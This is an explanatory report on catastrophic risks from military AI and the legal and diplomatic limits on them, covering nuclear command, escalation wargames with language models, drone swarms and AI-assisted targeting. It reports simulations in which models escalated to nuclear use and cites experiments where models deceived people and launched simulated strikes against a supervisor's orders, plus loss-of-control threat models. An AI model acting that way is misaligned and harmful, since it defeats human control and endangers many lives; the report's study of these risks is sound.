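|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken strike that kills 170 people | No | No | No | No |
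| Drone swarm that kills 5,000 people in a city | Yes | No | No | No |
| Military malware that escapes its target | Probably not | No | Yes | No |
| Nuclear bomb on one city, without retaliation | Yes | No | No | Not in a large country |
| Engineered pandemic | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| Nuclear war between great powers | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |

A practical threshold for catastrophe when comparing military systems is thousands of deaths from one connected chain of events. This includes the destruction of a city and excludes nearly all individual air strikes. Five dangers could reach this threshold, at least in theory.

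### AI in nuclear warning, command and launch

The most direct danger is an AI that can launch nuclear weapons by itself, because a single malfunction could start a war. Most nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of launch decisions, so an AI is more likely to cause a nuclear war by misleading the humans who make those decisions.

In 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the alarm was false. An AI system could make a similar mistake, and the officer on duty might trust it more, especially if other software seemed to confirm the warning. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in their information. His warning extends to AI in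 conventional systems outside the nuclear chain of command, since its output may still reach decision-makers.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that today's AI is already dangerous enough because it could amplify leaders' blind spots, overload them with information and speed up a crisis.

Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, describes how AI could also weaken a country's confidence that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, for instance by helping an enemy find its missile submarines. The country might then plan to launch earlier in a crisis, before it lost the submarines. This could happen even if the software worked perfectly, so testing would not reveal a fault.

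The evidence for these risks is mostly arguments and old near misses. The 1983 false alarm came from a system without modern AI, and better software might have recognised the sunlight that caused it. But the severity of these risks isn't in doubt, and officers may find it hardest to overrule a warning system that is nearly always right.

### Fast unintended escalation

Suppose two hostile countries patrol a border with armed drones. One drone misclassifies jamming as an attack and fires. The other side's defences respond automatically, and within minutes dozens of soldiers are dead and each government believes the other started it. Garcia worries that this speed would push leaders into authorising a response before they understood what had happened.

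Financial markets have had a similar problem. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another, and then mostly recovered. Stock exchanges can halt trading when this happens, but two armies at war have no shared way to halt their systems.

A border clash would kill thousands of people only if it grew into a much larger war, and humans would have many chances to stop the escalation. The outcome would therefore depend partly on the advice leaders received, some of which may come from language models.

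### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which five language models ran imaginary countries. All five escalated, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

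At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear move, and a rule that simulated accidents turned it into all-out war. (Some of Payne's footnotes describe these moves as deliberate, but the main text is clear that they were not.)

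GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. But anyone who had tested the model only in games without a deadline would have thought it much safer than it was.

The rules also encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that had escalated more gained territory, and the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war at the same time. A human leader who believed nuclear war worked this way might escalate too. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and there were no human players for comparison.

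League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result from Payne's, using a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers. Their models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The models avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson gave that side the goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell why their results differ from Payne's.

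The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used separate questions instead of a continuous game. It had 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the countries and some of the wording. Eight models answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and making nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

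Payne's 95% is a share of games, while the 2% from Jensen and colleagues is a share of answers, so the gap between them is smaller than it looks. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include at least one strike. Payne's rules and scenarios may explain much of the remaining gap.

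The models' inconsistency may be more worrying than their aggressive advice. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A president who asked such a model for advice could get a different answer by asking again.

Language can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy its opponent without risk of retaliation. Each model answered 30 times in each scenario and language. The table shows how often four of them chose to launch.

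| Model | Prompt | Country is losing | Sides are level | Country is winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | English | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Japanese | 90% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | English | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Japanese | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | English | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Japanese | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | English | 100% | 100% | 100% |
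| GPT-5.2 | Japanese | 100% | 93% | 97% |

The high rates are weak evidence about real crises, because Touchent presented the task as a game, left civilians and morality out of the prompt, and made launching a certain win. The differences between the rates are more informative. Telling Claude Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate in the winning scenario from 40% to 93%, although the scenario was unchanged. When it was given the same English prompt but told to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%.

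Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, see this sensitivity as an opportunity to reduce escalation. They repeated part of the 2024 experiment with a small model, running each version ten times. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear strikes. Making its output less random cut the score by up to 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

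This is useful advice for anyone who already uses such a model, but it is weaker as an argument against restrictions because Elbaum and Panter tested only one model and didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals. The same method might also make a model less peaceful, if fifty words are enough to change its behavior.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that these games reveal how language models behave, not how human leaders would. They suspect that models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, with much less about backing down. They are right about what the games measure, but armies that use models as advisers need to know how the models behave. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that such games can expose a model's faults but cannot show that it is safe. The games also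 cannot show that a model is more dangerous than a general unless human players face the same choices.

### Cheap swarms used for mass killing

In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones it had smuggled into the country in lorries. President Zelensky said the operation involved as many operators as drones. If software could replace the operators, a small team might be able to launch thousands of drones and have them kill everyone in a district, or everyone of a certain appearance. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has argued for this reason that autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction.

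If each drone costs $1,000 and one in four kills somebody, killing 10,000 people would take 40,000 drones and $40 million, which many armies could afford.

No publicly documented attack comes close to this. The attacker would have to store, charge and launch all those drones, and defenders could use jamming, nets and guns. An army that wants to kill 10,000 civilians can also do it with artillery. Autonomy would mainly reduce the number of soldiers who might refuse to take part, and make it easier to choose victims by their appearance.

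### Biological, chemical and cyber attacks

AI might also help people make or use other weapons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this as a short causal chain in which someone who already intends a biological or chemical attack uses a capable model to carry it out more effectively.

Researchers can measure part of this effect with the trials described in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Volunteers work on a task such as planning an attack, all with internet access but only some with a language model. Experts grade the plans, and the difference in grades between the two groups shows how much the model helped.

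Turning a good plan into a working weapon is hard. Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult with trained chemists, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed fewer than twenty people. A biological weapon could be far worse because an infection can spread from person to person, so even modest help from AI in making one would matter more than similar help with a chemical weapon.

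Large armies can hire specialists, so a chatbot would probably help them less than it would help a small group. But a public chatbot that helps a terrorist is not a military AI system, and rules written for armies would not cover it. Much of this danger is therefore a matter for general AI regulation.

The main doubt about cyber attacks is how many people they would kill. Cutting off a country's electricity for several weeks in winter could kill thousands of people through cold and failing hospitals, but no known cyber attack has done anything like that.

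### Loss of human control

Loss of control can mean anything from a drone ignoring a recall order to an AI that nobody can ever stop. Stix and colleagues sort these cases by severity and persistence. "Deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

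An army could give an AI access to weapons and networks, along with permission to act quickly. If the AI then malfunctioned or pursued a goal its operators didn't intend, they might be unable to stop it because it acted too fast or found ways around their attempts.

The evidence comes from simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites experiments in which models deceived people without being told to and launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. These results are a good reason not to rely on a written order as the only safeguard, but they don't show that a model could get past a physical lock or a second officer's key.

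Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, but think it highly likely that society will face a threat of this kind at some point. Even if they are right, we can infer little about the next ten years, since almost any possible accident will happen eventually. They advise giving an AI only the access and permissions it needs for its task. An army could follow this advice even if its generals thought extinction far-fetched, because doing so would also limit the damage from ordinary malfunctions.

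### How speculative are these dangers?

Sceptics are right that none of these catastrophes has happened. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* dismisses abstract games between models as offering "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics". Stix and colleagues themselves worry that "crying wolf" over minor incidents would make people more sceptical of serious ones.

But the lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence. The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear attack. By the 3/*n* rule, that rules out only an annual chance above about 4%, even if every year carried the same risk. A 1% annual chance would easily fit the record and still make a nuclear attack more likely than not within 70 years. Hardly any of those 81 years involved modern AI, so the record is even weaker evidence about its effects.

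The sceptics' case is also stronger against some dangers than others. False nuclear alarms have already happened, and AI would only need to make them more frequent or more convincing. A swarm massacre would require someone to scale up technology that mostly exists. Loss of control in the strict sense would require an AI that defeats every attempt to stop it, and no military system is known to have come close to doing so.

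### Can ordinary strikes add up to a catastrophe?

Air strikes already kill civilians. AI may help an army carry out many more such strikes, so the total harm could be catastrophic even if no single strike is.

Air Force Times reported that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, with Maven supplying hundreds of coordinates and Claude drafting legal justifications for the strikes. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a strike on a primary school in Minab on the same day killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils.

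Gizmodo reported that President Trump blamed Iran for the school strike, but a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States at fault. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that outdated targeting data may have caused the strike. Nobody has publicly established that AI selected the school. Futurism, citing the New York Times, reported that investigators were examining that possibility, although officials called the bombing human error whether or not AI was involved. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who also blamed humans.

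Both explanations could be partly right. Failing to update a database is a human mistake, but officers who have to get through hundreds of targets a day are less likely to notice it.

The Israeli military has acknowledged using software to help it produce targets quickly in Gaza. Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths in the war, without separating civilians from fighters. The unnamed officers who described Lavender to +972 made more serious claims about AI, saying that early in the war the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one low-ranking militant. The Israeli military rejected their account and said it assesses the expected civilian harm of each strike. Nobody outside the military can tell how many of the dead would have lived if it had chosen its targets without AI.

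If the officers' account is true, ordinary strikes added up to a catastrophe because software supplied thousands of names and commanders set a high limit on civilian deaths for each one. A shorter list or a lower limit would have meant fewer deaths. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds that civilian harm can come to seem normal once an army uses such software out of habit.

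An obvious objection to adding up strikes in this way is that almost any common weapon will pass the threshold if every death in a long war counts towards the total. Rifles have killed millions of people, one or a few at a time, but hardly anyone calls the rifle a catastrophic technology.

One setting in a targeting program can affect every strike, whereas thousands of soldiers with rifles make separate decisions. If an army lowers the program's confidence threshold for classifying someone as a militant, it may add thousands of names to its target list overnight. It therefore makes sense to count deaths as one event when they share a cause of this kind, such as a software fault or a campaign-wide limit on civilian deaths. Deaths should not be counted as one event merely because they happened in the same war.

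Applying this rule would require records of which strikes the software influenced. A US military spokesperson told Airwars that the military has "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes used AI (*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). An army without those records could mistake a single fault affecting hundreds of strikes for hundreds of unrelated accidents.

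## Does the law of war already forbid catastrophic risks?

International law has no general ban on causing a catastrophe in war. States have banned certain weapons and protected certain targets because of the harm that could follow, and those rules cover some of the dangers from military AI. But the main limit on civilian deaths depends on the military advantage of each attack and covers only harm the attacker could have expected.

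### Why proportionality has no ceiling

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977. Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol sets no maximum number of deaths and no method for comparing lives with military advantage.

Gillard (2018) points out in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities* that military manuals don't define "excessive" either. They mostly give easy examples. Bombing a lone fuel tanker in the middle of a crowded city would be excessive, while bombing an ammunition depot next to a farmer ploughing a field would not.

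Because the rule compares two things, a hundred deaths could be lawful in one attack even if ten would be too many in another. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that also helps states interpret the law of war, gives an example in its report on an expert meeting about proportionality. According to the ICRC, a German federal prosecutor who examined an air strike on fuel tankers in Afghanistan concluded that it would have been proportionate even if the attackers had expected dozens of civilian deaths, because it would destroy the tankers and kill senior Taliban.

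Courts have done little to clarify the limit. Judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found that attacking a crowd of about 200 people at a football match, including soldiers and many children, would clearly cause excessive harm. But Gillard notes that the judges also doubted whether the attackers knew any soldiers were there. If the attackers were not aiming at soldiers, the attack was illegal without any need to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

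In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the ICRC argued for something closer to a fixed limit on civilian losses. It denied that a large enough military advantage could justify very high civilian losses, and concluded that incidental losses "should never be extensive". On this reading, some attacks would be illegal whatever they achieved, much as British regulators normally refuse risks in their top region. Lawyers still disagree about this reading, as *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* records.

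The treaty's wording favours the ICRC's critics. "Excessive" compares harm with advantage, while "extensive" describes only the harm, and the states that negotiated the rule chose "excessive". The ICRC can fairly reply that the Protocol's basic purpose is to protect civilians. But the ICRC's reading also sets no numerical limit, so a general who expected an attack to kill 2,000 civilians and win the war could still not be sure whether it was legal.

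The proportionality rule also handles unlikely disasters poorly. Gillard explains that attackers should give less weight to less likely harm. If a commander did this by multiplying the number of deaths by their probability, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people would count the same as ten certain deaths. The law doesn't require this calculation, and a cautious commander could give the larger disaster extra weight, but the rule doesn't clearly oblige commanders to do so.

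Attackers must consider some indirect harm. If bombing a power station would stop a city's water treatment and cause an epidemic, Gillard would count the deaths from disease as long as the attackers could reasonably have foreseen them. A few experts at the ICRC's meeting preferred to count only short-term effects, and one would have counted only harm that followed in a single step. Gillard's view fits the text better, because the text requires the military advantage, but not the civilian harm, to be "direct". That view also matters more for catastrophes, which often happen through a chain of events.

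### Weapons whose effects nobody can limit

Article 51(4) bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks with weapons or methods that cannot be aimed at a specific military target, or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. In a paper on explosive weapons, the ICRC (2020) describes the bans on indiscriminate attacks as absolute, so an army cannot argue that complying wasn't feasible.

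A contagious pathogen is the clearest example of a weapon whose effects nobody can limit. Malware that spreads by itself could be another if it physically harmed civilians or their property.

Human Rights Watch relies partly on this rule when it objects to armies using AI that they poorly understand. It argues that nobody can limit a system's effects without being able to anticipate them. An army that accepted this argument would have to give up some systems, however useful they were.

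The argument is right about some systems but too broad as a general rule. Suppose an army sends a small drone to attack warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea. Nobody can predict which ship it will hit, but the army can still limit the damage through the drone's range, battery and two-kilogram warhead. The same unpredictability would be much harder to defend in a drone carrying a large bomb over a city.

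It is also unclear how predictable a system has to be. Every weapon sometimes misses, and Article 51(4) doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate.

Human Rights Watch makes this argument in a briefing about decision-support systems, but it is harder to apply to them. If software nominates a school as a target by mistake and an officer bombs it, the bomb has its expected effects. The officer's mistake was to trust the nomination, which Article 57 addresses more directly by requiring attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify their targets. Human Rights Watch adds that an army cannot choose software that speeds up its attacks and then use the lack of time as an excuse for not checking.

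### Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations

Some rules in the Protocol depend on how bad the consequences could be. Article 56 protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military targets, if an attack "may cause the release of dangerous forces" and severe civilian losses as a result. It also protects other military targets at or near these sites if attacking them could have the same effect.

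Article 56 is stricter than proportionality because an ordinary military advantage is not enough to justify the attack. But the protection has exceptions:

- A dam or dyke loses it if the enemy uses the structure for something other than its normal function, in regular, significant and direct support of military operations.
- A nuclear power station loses it if it supplies electricity in regular, significant and direct support of military operations.
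- Another military target nearby loses it if the enemy uses the target for the same kind of support.

In each case, the attack must also be the only feasible way to end that support. The attackers must still respect proportionality and take all practical precautions against a flood or a release of radiation. Article 56 therefore makes a catastrophic attack much harder to justify but does not rule it out.

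### Damage to the environment

Articles 35(3) and 55 forbid methods of warfare if the army using them intends or can expect "widespread, long-term and severe" environmental damage. They make no exception for attacks with a great military advantage.

However, the threshold is very high. The damage has to meet all three conditions, and some negotiators took "long-term" to mean at least twenty or thirty years. A targeting error that set fire to an oil refinery would probably not qualify. A large nuclear war would qualify, but Britain and France joined the Protocol on the understanding that its new rules do not apply to nuclear weapons.

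The corresponding war crime is narrower, because the statute of the International Criminal Court requires prosecutors to show that the attackers knew the environmental damage would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. A state could therefore break the Protocol's rule without any of its officers committing a crime.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 come closest in existing law to a top risk level. States that join them promise never to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons under any circumstances. The chemical treaty also expressly forbids using them or making military preparations to use them.

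A chemical shell that would kill one soldier is just as illegal as one that would kill a thousand civilians, so nobody applying the ban has to estimate how many people a particular weapon would kill or weigh those deaths against a military advantage.

Neither treaty mentions AI, but both cover some uses of it. An army that used a model to design a pathogen for an attack would be developing a biological weapon, even if it never released the pathogen. Defensive research is harder to classify. The biological treaty allows work with dangerous agents for protective purposes, but a model that predicts which mutations could defeat a vaccine might help people design a weapon as well as improve the vaccine.

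### The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons

No comparable ban on nuclear weapons binds the states that have them. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion, which has legal authority but does not bind states.

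The judges found unanimously that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons and that any use of them must comply with the law of war. They also found, by eleven votes to three, no complete and universal ban in treaties or customary law.

The judges then split seven to seven on the main conclusion, and the president's casting vote carried it. The Court held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally" be illegal under the law of war. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether this would also be true "in an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. Three of the seven dissenters objected because they thought nuclear weapons were illegal in every circumstance.

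The Court also left open whether a small nuclear weapon could be lawful if a state used it far from civilians. Some governments had argued that it could, but the judges did not think they had enough information to decide.

The opinion is strong evidence that severity alone does not make a weapon illegal under existing law. The Court accepted that nuclear weapons could destroy all civilisation and still did not find a complete ban. (A separate treaty banning them has been in force since 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.)

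The judges' possible exception suggests an argument against autonomous launch, although they were not asked about AI. Somebody would have to judge that the survival of the state was at stake, and a government would find it hard to defend leaving that judgment to software that could mistake sunlight for missiles.

### The right to life

Human rights law also applies in war. Its main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, forbids arbitrary killing. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice held that this protection continues during armed conflict, but that the law of war determines which killings are arbitrary. An attack that satisfies the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions will therefore rarely violate the right to life.

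The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, took a stricter view in 2018. It considered nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction incompatible with the right to life because they can kill "on a catastrophic scale". It also thought states should not develop and deploy autonomous weapons unless their use would respect that right. But its interpretations are not binding, and the United States has long maintained that the covenant does not apply to its actions abroad.

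Human rights law is probably more useful before a war starts. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that human rights law applies throughout a system's life cycle, and that governments should not use "national security" as a blanket excuse to avoid regulation. For example, if an army trains a targeting program on data from mass surveillance, people could challenge the surveillance as a breach of privacy long before anyone fires a weapon.

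Diplomats have shown limited interest in this approach. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) report in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism* that most delegations at the UN's June 2026 exchanges affirmed that human rights law applies, but spent most of the legal discussion on the law of war. The United States and Israel did not actively participate.

Joris and her co-authors also point to General Assembly resolution 78/265, which calls on states not to use AI that cannot comply with human rights law or that poses "undue risks" to human rights. The resolution is not binding and is expressly about AI outside the military domain, which undercuts its promise as a basis for limiting military AI.

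### The Martens Clause

The Martens Clause, which Panwar cites against weapons that hunt people, might help forbid catastrophic risks where no specific rule applies. It dates from 1899 and invokes established custom, humanity and the public conscience.

Lawyers disagree about what legal effect the clause has by itself. On a narrow reading, it only restates that customary law still binds states where a treaty doesn't cover an issue. Others use it to interpret unclear rules in favour of protecting people. On the broadest reading, a weapon could be illegal simply because it offends humanity or the public conscience.

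States disagreed about this in the nuclear weapons case. Russia argued that modern treaties had made the Martens clause redundant, and Britain argued that a ban would have to rest on another rule of customary law. The Court found that the clause still applied and had been effective in dealing with rapid changes in military technology, but did not treat it as enough to ban nuclear weapons.

This makes the broadest reading of the clause hard to rely on. If the public conscience did not clearly outlaw a weapon that can destroy a city, it is unlikely on its own to outlaw a targeting program. It is also unclear how to measure the public conscience, since opinion polls change and governments that want a weapon can argue that their own citizens support it. The clause is a good reason to interpret existing rules strictly and to negotiate new ones, but it is a weak substitute for those rules.

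### A strike near a dam

Suppose an army that has accepted the Protocol wants to bomb a weapons depot 200 metres from a dam. An AI system estimates the flood risk and recommends the strike. The estimate uses last summer's water level, although the reservoir is now full, and population data that leaves out the refugees who have moved into the valley.

| | AI system's estimate | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
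| Chance that the strike breaks the dam | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5 |
| Deaths if the dam breaks | 10 | 3,000 |
| Average deaths from a flood | 0.01 | 600 |

The commander approves the strike, the dam breaks and 3,000 people die.

Given the true figures, Article 56 would forbid the strike unless the depot was in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and bombing it was the only feasible way to end that support. If the army could have attacked the trucks leaving the depot instead, the exception would not apply. Even if it did apply, 600 expected deaths would probably be excessive compared with the military advantage of destroying an ordinary depot.

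But lawyers judge an attack by what the attackers knew, or could reasonably have found out, when they planned it. On the system's figures, the strike easily passes the proportionality test. The commander might also have concluded that a 1 in 1,000 chance was too small to trigger Article 56, though the words "may cause" suggest otherwise.

The main legal question is therefore whether the commander should have trusted the estimate. The experts at the ICRC's meeting agreed that commanders must actively look for relevant information and consult specialists when these are reasonably available. One example of such consultation was an army that asked refinery engineers for advice before attacking oil facilities held by the Islamic State. The ICRC similarly expects commanders to use technical advice for cyber attacks. The experts disagreed about whether an army has a general duty to have specialists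 for commanders to consult.

If the army had planned the strike for several days, it probably broke the law by not having an engineer check the estimate against a recent satellite picture. Flooding is an obvious danger near a dam, and the check would have taken little effort. The case would be less clear if the commander had ten minutes before missiles left the depot for the front. Human Rights Watch's argument about time pressure is convincing when an army chooses to hurry, but less so when the enemy forces it to.

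The commander would probably not be guilty of a war crime in either case. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, such an attack is a war crime only if the attacker knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive, and this commander expected almost none.

A state, by contrast, can be responsible for breaking the law of war even if none of its officers had a guilty mind, so it might owe compensation for failing to check the estimate. But this depends on showing that it broke a rule. If even a careful engineer would have missed the error, the state might not have broken any rule, even though 3,000 people died.

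### Malfunctions and escalation

The law is even less clear when nobody chose the target. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and its duty to verify targets applies to those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. If a software fault makes a patrol drone fire on a village, lawyers could dispute whether this was legally an attack.

They could instead examine the decision to send out the drone. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, which should rule out using a drone with known faults. But the Protocol has no testing standard, so an army could argue that it took enough care by following its own procedures.

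Escalation is a bigger gap in the law. Suppose an AI system recommends sinking a nuclear-armed enemy's warship. The ship is a lawful target and no civilians are nearby, so the strike is proportionate. If the enemy responds with a nuclear attack, millions of people could die, but those deaths would not normally count in the strike's proportionality assessment. Gillard excludes harm that results from someone else's conduct rather than from the physical effects of the attack.

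There are good reasons for this exclusion. If a country had to count the people its enemy might kill in revenge, an aggressor could make attacks on itself unlawful by threatening massacres. But the exclusion also means that an attack can comply with the law of war and still be the most dangerous decision of the conflict. The UN Charter restricts when states may use force at all, but a government that acts on a convincing false alarm will believe it is defending itself.

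### Risks created during development

Most of the law of war applies only once a conflict has begun. The legal review under Article 36 comes earlier, but the reviewers check whether using a weapon would be illegal, not whether building it is too dangerous. A lawyer could correctly approve a swarm for use against tanks without considering what would happen if someone stole its software.

Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that systems such as Lavender could in principle pass an Article 36 review, because the main problem is how armies use them. A system's purpose can also change after approval. Project Maven began as a video analysis tool, which operators later adapted for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey think such a change should trigger a new review.

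The biological and chemical weapons treaties show that states can regulate weapons at the development stage when they want to. No comparable treaty covers an army that trains an AI system to control its networks and weapons and then cannot shut it down. If this happened in peacetime, human rights law and national safety rules might apply, but the rules on proportionality and indiscriminate attacks would not.

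### States outside the Protocol

Pocar notes in *To What Extent is Protocol I Customary International Law?* that a treaty normally binds only the states that have joined it. According to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan have signed but not ratified it, and Israel and India have not signed it. Four of the nine nuclear-armed states are therefore not parties to it.

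Customary law still prohibits these states from attacking civilians. It includes distinction, proportionality and the ban on indiscriminate attacks, and it binds states whether or not they have joined the Protocol. Assaad and Dorsey say the duty to review new weapons is arguably custom as well.

The rules that depend most on severity have weaker legal standing. The United States has objected to the Protocol's rules on the environment and on dams. In its 2005 study of customary law, the ICRC found only a duty to take "particular care" when attacking dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, which is much less demanding than Article 56. Since neither the United States nor Iran had ratified the Protocol, Article 56 did not bind American forces in the 2026 campaign, even though Iran has large dams and a working nuclear power station at Bushehr.

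## What limits have states accepted or refused?

States could close the gaps in the law of war by agreeing on new limits for military AI, but they have not yet agreed on a binding rule written specifically for it. Their firmest promises are to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. Most states want a treaty on autonomous weapons, but Russia and the United States have resisted one. Governments have promised very little about targeting software.

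### Nuclear launch decisions

In a 2022 paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration later used the same phrase in its list of prohibited uses of AI.

China joined a narrower promise two years later. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The promise was a political commitment, with no inspections or other way to check compliance.

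The 2024 Lima statement covers only the decision itself. If warning software falsely detected an attack and a president ordered a nuclear strike, the president would have kept the promise, because a human made the decision. The 2022 wording is better because it also covers "informing" the decision. Even so, the Lima statement was worth having because it ruled out the most dangerous design, a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself. Both countries gave up little by agreeing to it, since neither is known to want such a machine.

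### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in autumn 2026. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, China's state news agency published a list of what they had agreed, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026). It includes plans for an AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, a communication channel for AI incidents, and a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which the two militaries agreed to conclude "as soon as possible". These measures don't limit what either military can build, but the channel and memorandum could help one side quickly explain that a drone had fired by mistake.

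The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). China gave a vaguer account, saying the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

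Bessent's two phrases describe different limits. If a human has to be involved in any military decision that AI makes, both countries might have to give up defences that shoot down missiles faster than a person can react. If the limit applies only to major actions, someone has to define "major". Either way, "involved" is a weak requirement, because an officer who approves three targets a minute is involved in all of them. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

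Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons. His account implies a human role in launching a nuclear attack, since that would be a major military action, but the Lima statement is the clearer promise. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the new understanding in writing.

### The vote on AI in nuclear command

Many states without nuclear weapons wanted all the nuclear powers to accept the same limit. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico drafted a General Assembly resolution, the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems. It demanded human control and oversight, and encouraged states to develop confidence-building measures and voluntarily report what they had done to relevant forums.

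The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23.

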